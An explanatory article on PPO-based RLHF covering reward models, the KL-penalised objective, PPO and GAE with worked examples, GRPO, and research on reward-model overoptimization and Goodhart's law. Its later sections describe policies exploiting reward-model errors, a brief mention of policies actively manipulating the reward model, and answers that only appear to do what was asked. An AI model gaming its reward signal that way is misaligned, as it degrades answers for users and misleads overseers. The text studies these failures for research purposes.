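# The limits of PPO-based RLHF for language models: learned reward models, long responses and exploration

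## How does PPO-based RLHF train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its initial training on large amounts of text makes it good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from following instructions. RLHF collects human judgements about which of two answers is better, trains a second network on those judgements, and uses that network's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The classic recipe uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this last step. This recipe turned raw language models into usable assistants, but it has known weaknesses. The score can diverge from what people want, training can break down on long answers,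 and a model that practises only on its own answers may never find a better way of reasoning.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

Researchers used games and simulated robots to refine the idea of learning a reward from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behaviour they preferred. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained an agent against it, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of human time was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. They used other reinforcement learning algorithms because PPO came out a month later.

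*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used PPO to train models that summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, whereas PPO has the most difficulty with much longer responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) then applied the same method to all kinds of user requests to produce InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the largest version's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

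The standard form of PPO-based RLHF is still the three stages used to train InstructGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The third stage, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, needed no human labels: the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the model to raise its scores. The last two stages can be repeated with fresh comparisons, but Ouyang and colleagues collected most of theirs on answers from the supervised model. Their reward model therefore learned mainly from text like the model's output at the start of the third stage, and less from text like its output at the end.

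In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It gives a probability to each possible next token. A frozen copy of the policy from before the third stage serves as the reference model for measuring how far training has moved the policy.

### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, it returns a score $r(x,y)$. People supply choices and never scores, so the training needs an assumption that links the two. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the scores:

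$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training then minimizes the negative log-probability of the choices that people actually made, with $y_w$ for the response they preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected:

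$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so confident mistakes account for most of the correction. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, Ouyang and colleagues could shift all the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. They also had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled these pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch.

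The reward model learns its score from the noisy judgments of a particular group of people. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small gap suggests that the models learned some preferences the labelers shared. But the models still disagreed with the held-out labelers on about 30% of pairs, and these figures don't distinguish cases where the model was wrong from those where the labeler made a mistake or had unusual taste.

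### The objective and its optimum

A policy that maximized the score alone could drift towards any text for which the reward model happens to output a high number. RLHF therefore charges the policy for its distance from the reference model. Over prompts $x$ from the training set and responses $y$ that the policy writes, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

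The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens and the penalty splits into one term per token.

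This objective has an exact solution, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short derivation. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The policy that maximizes the objective is $\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This follows because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

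The optimal policy therefore reweights the answers the reference model already gives. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B scores one point higher. The optimal policy gives B 23% of the time at $\beta=1$, 86% at $\beta=0.25$, and almost always at $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$, a one-point lead can thus outweigh a large difference in the reference model's probabilities, whether the lead reflects real quality or a reward model error. But an answer that is extremely unlikely under the reference model can remain rare. If B started at one chance in a trillion, the same lead at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply its odds by about 22,000, raising its probability to only about two in a hundred million.

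The derivation assumes that the policy can take any form. PPO trains one particular network on a finite number of sampled responses, so $\pi^*$ is the target of training, and an actual run may end at a different policy.

### One PPO update

To apply PPO to text, one treats the prompt and the response so far as the state and the next token as the action. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, list four networks that have to work together:

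| Network | Role | Does it change during this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the responses | yes |
| Critic, or value model | predicts from a partial response the reward still to come | yes |
| Reward model | scores the complete response | no |
| Reference model | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | no |

In the summarization work, all four models were the same size, which gives an idea of how much memory PPO needs. Both OpenAI teams started the critic as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters separate from the policy's because otherwise the critic's early updates damaged the policy.

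An update starts with a batch of prompts, to which the policy writes responses. The reward model reads each finished response and attaches its score to the last token. Every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty. Writing $s_t$ for the text before token $t$, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

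Which tokens deserve the credit for the final score? PPO answers with an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better things went from that token on than the policy's average from the same point. The critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ stands in for that average. The standard estimator is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It takes the critic's one-step errors and adds them up with shrinking weights:

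$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. RLHF normally sets it to 1, so $\lambda$ alone determines how far ahead the advantage estimate looks. With $\lambda=0$, each token's advantage depends only on its immediate reward and the next change in the critic's prediction. This keeps noise low, but the critic's errors directly bias the update. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed reward from that token onward minus the critic's prediction at that token. This estimate is correct on average however poor the critic is, but it is noisy because it depends on everything that happens later in the response. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ trade bias against noise. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous, because more samples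 reduce noise, while a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so PPO tracks the probability ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's current parameters and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the policy at the moment of writing. The clipped objective is

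$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% within the update, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The clip does not apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely during the update, the minimum picks the unclipped term and the gradient step lowers the token's probability.

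In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was −0.39 with no restraint on the updates and 0.82 with the clip set to 0.2. The best variant that used a KL penalty instead scored 0.74. The policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, so this evidence for the customary 0.2 comes from a setting very different from language modelling.

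$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and the reference model are different. PPO updates $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ with every batch, and the clip restrains each update. Many small updates, each inside the clip range, can still add up to a large distance from the reference model, which stays fixed. The KL penalty restrains this drift throughout training.

The same pass also updates the critic. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction at each token and a target, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards that followed. The updated policy then generates the next batch of responses.

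### A response of four tokens

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "It is Canberra.", with the full stop as its fourth token. The reward model scores it 1.0. Let $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$. Earlier updates have raised the probability of "Canberra" from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.82. The logarithm of that ratio is about 1, so the token pays a penalty of 0.1. The other three tokens have the same probability in both models and pay nothing. The critic's predictions are invented:

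| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic's prediction before the token | $\delta_t$ (the advantage at $\lambda=0$) | Advantage at $\lambda=0.5$ | Advantage at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| is | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Canberra | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| . | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The response ends after the last token, so the value after it is 0 and $\delta_4 = 1.0 + 0 - 0.9 = 0.1$. At "Canberra", the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1, so $\delta_3 = -0.1 + 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The advantages are computed backwards from the last token. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 0.1 for the last token, $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$ for "Canberra", $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.35 \approx 0.28$ for the second token and about 0.14 for the first.

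At $\lambda=0.5$, the word that answers the question gets the largest advantage. At $\lambda=1$, the two empty words before it get larger advantages than it does, because the response went better than the critic had predicted at that point. Such distortions average out over many good and bad responses, which is why $\lambda=1$ needs more samples. At $\lambda=0.5$, however, the last token's error reaches "It" with a weight of only $0.5^3$, or one eighth. This shrinkage matters little over four tokens, but it becomes a serious problem over thousands.

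Suppose that two gradient steps have raised the probability of "is" from 0.50 to 0.65, a ratio of 1.3. At $\lambda=0.5$, the unclipped term is 0.36 and the clipped term is 0.33. PPO uses the smaller, clipped term, which does not depend on the policy, so the token contributes no gradient while its ratio stays above 1.2. The probability of "Canberra" has risen from 0.82 to 0.90, a ratio of 1.10, so its gradient still raises that probability. The critic's predictions are compared with the rewards that followed, which sum to 0.9 from each of the first three positions and 1.0 from the last, and its first estimate of 0.4 moves up.

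### GRPO, verifiable rewards and measures of variety

Much of the recent evidence on long responses and exploration comes from training that replaces one or two of these parts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, keeps the ratio and the clip but drops the critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response is assigned this advantage. If one response out of four receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, each token has an advantage of 1.73 in the successful response and −0.58 in the others.

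A verifiable reward is one that a program computes, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running unit tests on code. It replaces the learned reward model, and because it uses no human preferences, such training is RLHF only in a loose sense. Lambert adds that many reasoning versions of the RLHF code switch off the KL penalty, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not describe those runs.

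Since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, open work on reasoning has mostly used GRPO. This still appears to be true in late 2026. Lambert's textbook calls the method "particularly popular with reasoning tasks" and covers newer variants, such as one that computes a single ratio per response instead of one per token. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025; revised 2026) describes RLHF as still dominant for fitting models to human preferences. However, RLHF is a broader term than PPO, and some RLHF training now runs without a critic.

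Researchers who study exploration also use policy entropy and pass@k. Policy entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. At $k=1$ it measures reliability, while at large $k$ it is closer to measuring the share of problems the model can solve at all, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 independent attempts.

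### Where the training can go wrong

This process can go wrong in the reward, in how credit is assigned, or in which responses the policy ever samples. The closed-form optimum helps distinguish these problems.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ accounts for quality only through the score $r$, so a perfect optimizer would reproduce every error of the reward model and amplify it as $\beta$ gets smaller. A better critic or better clipping cannot correct these errors and may speed up the damage, since it brings the policy closer to the optimum of a faulty score. Past a certain point, answers can get worse while the score still rises, which researchers call overoptimization. In mathematics, a program that checks answers can avoid much of this problem, but no such program exists for judging whether a condolence letter is tactful.

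Even if every score were correct, PPO would still have trouble assigning credit to individual tokens. It gets one score for the whole response and has to divide it among perhaps thousands of tokens, using a critic that can be wrong and a clip that treats each token separately. GRPO avoids the critic's errors by giving every token in a response the same credit. Zheng and colleagues cite both sparse reward and inefficient exploration to explain why PPO is so sensitive to its settings when it is used on language models.

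Exploration concerns which text the policy generates. PPO computes its gradients only from that text, so even a good line of reasoning receives no score or advantage if the policy never samples it. The KL penalty further limits exploration by pulling the policy towards the reference model's output distribution.

The same division determines how far an experiment's results apply to PPO-based RLHF. GRPO with an answer checker has no learned reward and no critic, so experiments with it provide evidence about sampling and the clipped ratio, which both algorithms share, but almost none about reward-model errors or GAE. Experiments using PPO with GAE and an answer checker test the critic, but not how well it would work with a reward model's noisier scores.

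## Why does a higher reward-model score stop meaning a better answer?

A reward model can correctly score almost every response the reference model writes and still steer the policy toward worse answers. Training changes which responses the policy produces, so an error on a rare response, harmless at first, can eventually determine most of what the policy writes.

### A rare response takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The reference model can give three responses to a prompt, each with a true acceptability, which is the probability that the user finds it acceptable. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a feature that the preference data happened to reward but that has no value to the user. Response C is rare and has a lot of this feature. The last two columns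 give the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for two values of the KL coefficient β.

| Response | True acceptability | Score | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% | 77% | 31% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% | 19% | 0% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 4% | 69% |
| *Average score* | | | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| *Average acceptability* | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

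At β = 0.1, training works as intended and moves probability from B to A. C's 0.02 lead in score over A multiplies its odds against A by only $e^{0.02/0.1}\approx 1.2$. At β = 0.005, the same lead multiplies those odds by $e^{4}\approx 55$, which more than offsets C starting out about 25 times rarer than A. C overtakes A once β drops below roughly 0.006. Average acceptability peaks at about 0.86, near β = 0.035, then falls towards 0.4 as β decreases further, while the average score keeps rising.

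Checking the reward model on the reference model's own responses would have given little warning. On those responses, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability, and the reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses, far above the roughly 70% accuracy with which InstructGPT's reward models predicted labelers' choices. This kind of accuracy weights each error by how often the reference model produces the responses involved, and it rarely produces C.

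Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. They used PPO to train policies with different KL coefficients against an early version of their summarization reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their choices. They also tried picking the best of many samples by ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models.

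### Measuring the rise and fall

Human comparisons are too expensive to trace such a curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model without using those scores in training. In most runs they set the KL penalty to zero.

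They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The selected responses also follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original they computed as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. For n = 1,000, this is 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for the distance from the initial policy and $R$ for the gain in gold reward, Gao and colleagues fitted

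$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d)$$

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and these βs are unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first term is the gain from optimizing a useful signal, and the second is the loss from the signal's errors, which grows faster than the gain.

The peak of the PPO curve is where its derivative, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, is zero:

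$$d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,d^*$$

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d^*\approx4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It then declines slowly, returning to zero only at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 148 nats, where the policy is no better than when it started. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to β. If β fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak would move to about 106 nats and the gain there would rise to 3.1. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

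The best-of-n formula is better supported than the PPO one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before testing it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also checked that the PPO formula extrapolated from low to high KL divergence, but they had chosen it after trying several alternatives on their full set of curves. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

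### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. In the PPO fits, α hardly changed with reward-model size, while β shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A larger reward model therefore produced about the same early gains, but the policy could move further from its starting point before its answers got worse.

More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. The validation loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Above the 2,000 threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more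 data.

In Gao and colleagues' comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy did not find the reward model's mistakes sooner, though one might expect it to. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by present standards.

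The KL penalty is meant to prevent this. Gao and colleagues varied its strength, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that runs with and without the penalty had the same gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping the training early would. But it raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and the gold reward, so they left it out of their other experiments.

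If this holds generally, tuning the KL coefficient can keep a run from going past the peak but can't raise the peak. Tuning also doesn't reveal where the peak is. The proxy score rises both before and after it, so finding where to stop takes new human judgements. However, Gao and colleagues warned that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the initial policy. In their runs, this limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty did, and they could not explain why.

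Retraining the reward model along the way should do more than a penalty. Suppose that a run covers its distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model trained on the current policy's responses before each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With the illustrative values, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 3.0 at the same total distance. This figure is calculated from the fitted law, and Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally. The calculation must fail for large $k$, because otherwise the gain would grow without limit.

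KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Under PPO without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO needed a much larger divergence to reach the same gold reward, and also to overoptimize. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, with PPO reaching a somewhat higher peak. A safe KL budget for one method is therefore of little use in setting one for another.

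### Goodhart's law and its kinds

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from plain noise. Let the proxy score be $\hat X=X+Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. Selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. For normal variables, the best prediction of $X$ from $\hat X$ is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of $\hat X$, so

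$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the quality, a response that scores 3 points above average is only 2 points better on average. If the noise has four times the variance of the quality, the response is 0.6 points better. The score overstates the improvement in both cases, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Noise of this kind can therefore flatten the gold reward but never make it fall. Since the measured gold reward does fall, either the errors have some other distribution or something else causes the fall.

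Gao and colleagues think the cause is mainly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within that range but worse far beyond it. They link the β term in their formulas to this effect and the shortfall in α to noise. Causal Goodhart arises when a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. This would affect the curves in much the same way as noise, so the fits can't be used to distinguish the two. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable of that, and cautioned that their laws might break down for models that are.

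The three-response example shows why independence matters in the regressional case. The score differs from true acceptability by −0.28 for A, −0.12 for B and +0.24 for C. The error rises as the responses get worse, so selecting for a high score eventually means selecting for low quality.

### When the KL penalty offers no protection

The shape of the error distribution also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

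One construction raises the total probability of all responses that score above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, because each of these responses scores more than $t$. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$, where $q(t)$ is the reference model's probability of scoring above $t$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

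Suppose the reference model produces scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, and the policy raises that probability to $10/t$. At $t=1{,}000$, the policy gives 1% of its probability to responses that the reference model would produce once in a billion tries. This raises the average score by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.15 nats. At $t=100{,}000$, the divergence is 0.002 nats. If the reference probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold. In the heavy-tailed case with $t=1{,}000$, the policy still behaves like the reference model 99% of the time, so if the extreme scores are errors, its true quality has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

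Conversely, they prove that when errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without bound.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored random token sequences with both models and text from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the chat model and would gain only 0.02 to 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail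 at more extreme scores. PPO may also fail to reach a policy that is optimal in theory, because it may never sample the extreme-scoring responses that the policy uses.

Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold reward, even though light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should rule one out. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent, as in the three-response example. They show that even unbiased, light-tailed errors can stop higher scores from improving true quality if the size of the errors depends on that quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad responses exactly but make large errors on middling ones. The highest scores would then belong almost entirely to middling responses that the model overrated. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones they tested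 did not.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on scores from a small proxy reward model, after raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but at the 8th power a score of 2 becomes 256 while a score of 1 stays at 1. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward, measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed while the proxy score generally kept climbing.

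Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which average a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so penalize a policy far more for making a few responses vastly more likely. In the calculation above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 11.5. With the Rényi penalty, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. They present the experiment as a stress test and do not claim that ordinary reward models behave this way. The experiment also used GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group and so limits the advantage that a single huge score can get. PPO handles outliers differently, so the size of the effect may differ.

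### How much does more preference data buy?

Gao and colleagues had left open how the amount of preference data enters the law. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Suppose that the gold rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Shifting the average by δ produces a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ from the original distribution, so if the divergence can be at most $K$, the average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log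 m}$ above the average, so even perfect use of the data can't raise the reward by much more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. The largest possible gain is therefore roughly the smaller of these two limits.

The budget $K$ should therefore grow with $\log M$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks optimizing the reward model's errors. The full version uses $\log(pM)$ instead, where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Here $p$ represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

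To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by it. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization. With noiseless labels, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variance in these peaks. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, this form explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$.

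The evidence for very slow growth is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test, which was not significantly different from the square root. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, which are closer to what human annotators supply. They drew these from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. The fits dropped to around 95 or 96%, and plain $\log M$ did marginally better for the smallest proxy.

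Going from $10^4$ to $10^6$ comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 13.8, and the square root of that ratio is 1.22. Under the pure law with $p=1$, a hundred times as many labels would therefore add about 22% to the achievable gain, provided that the KL budget also grows by half. If only one response in a hundred were relevant to a given prompt ($p=0.01$), the same increase would add 41%, though to a smaller initial gain. The fitted curves also contain a constant $a$, which changes the percentage, and a million comparisons is more than three times the largest dataset in the experiment.

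The law describes the best point on the curve but not the fall beyond it. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They tested best-of-n and tilting, which applies the formula for $\pi^*$ directly to the 8,192 sampled responses. Neither method includes PPO's noise, its critic or its ability to move towards responses outside the sample. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget of 9 or 14 nats should not be taken as a setting for PPO.

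In both scaling studies the labels came from another reward model, so the proxies were trained on consistent labels and had to learn a function that a neural network can represent. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. A human labeler may choose an answer that only appears to do what was asked, and a policy trained on such choices can give worse answers while the gold reward is still going up.

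## What do models learn to exploit in a reward model?

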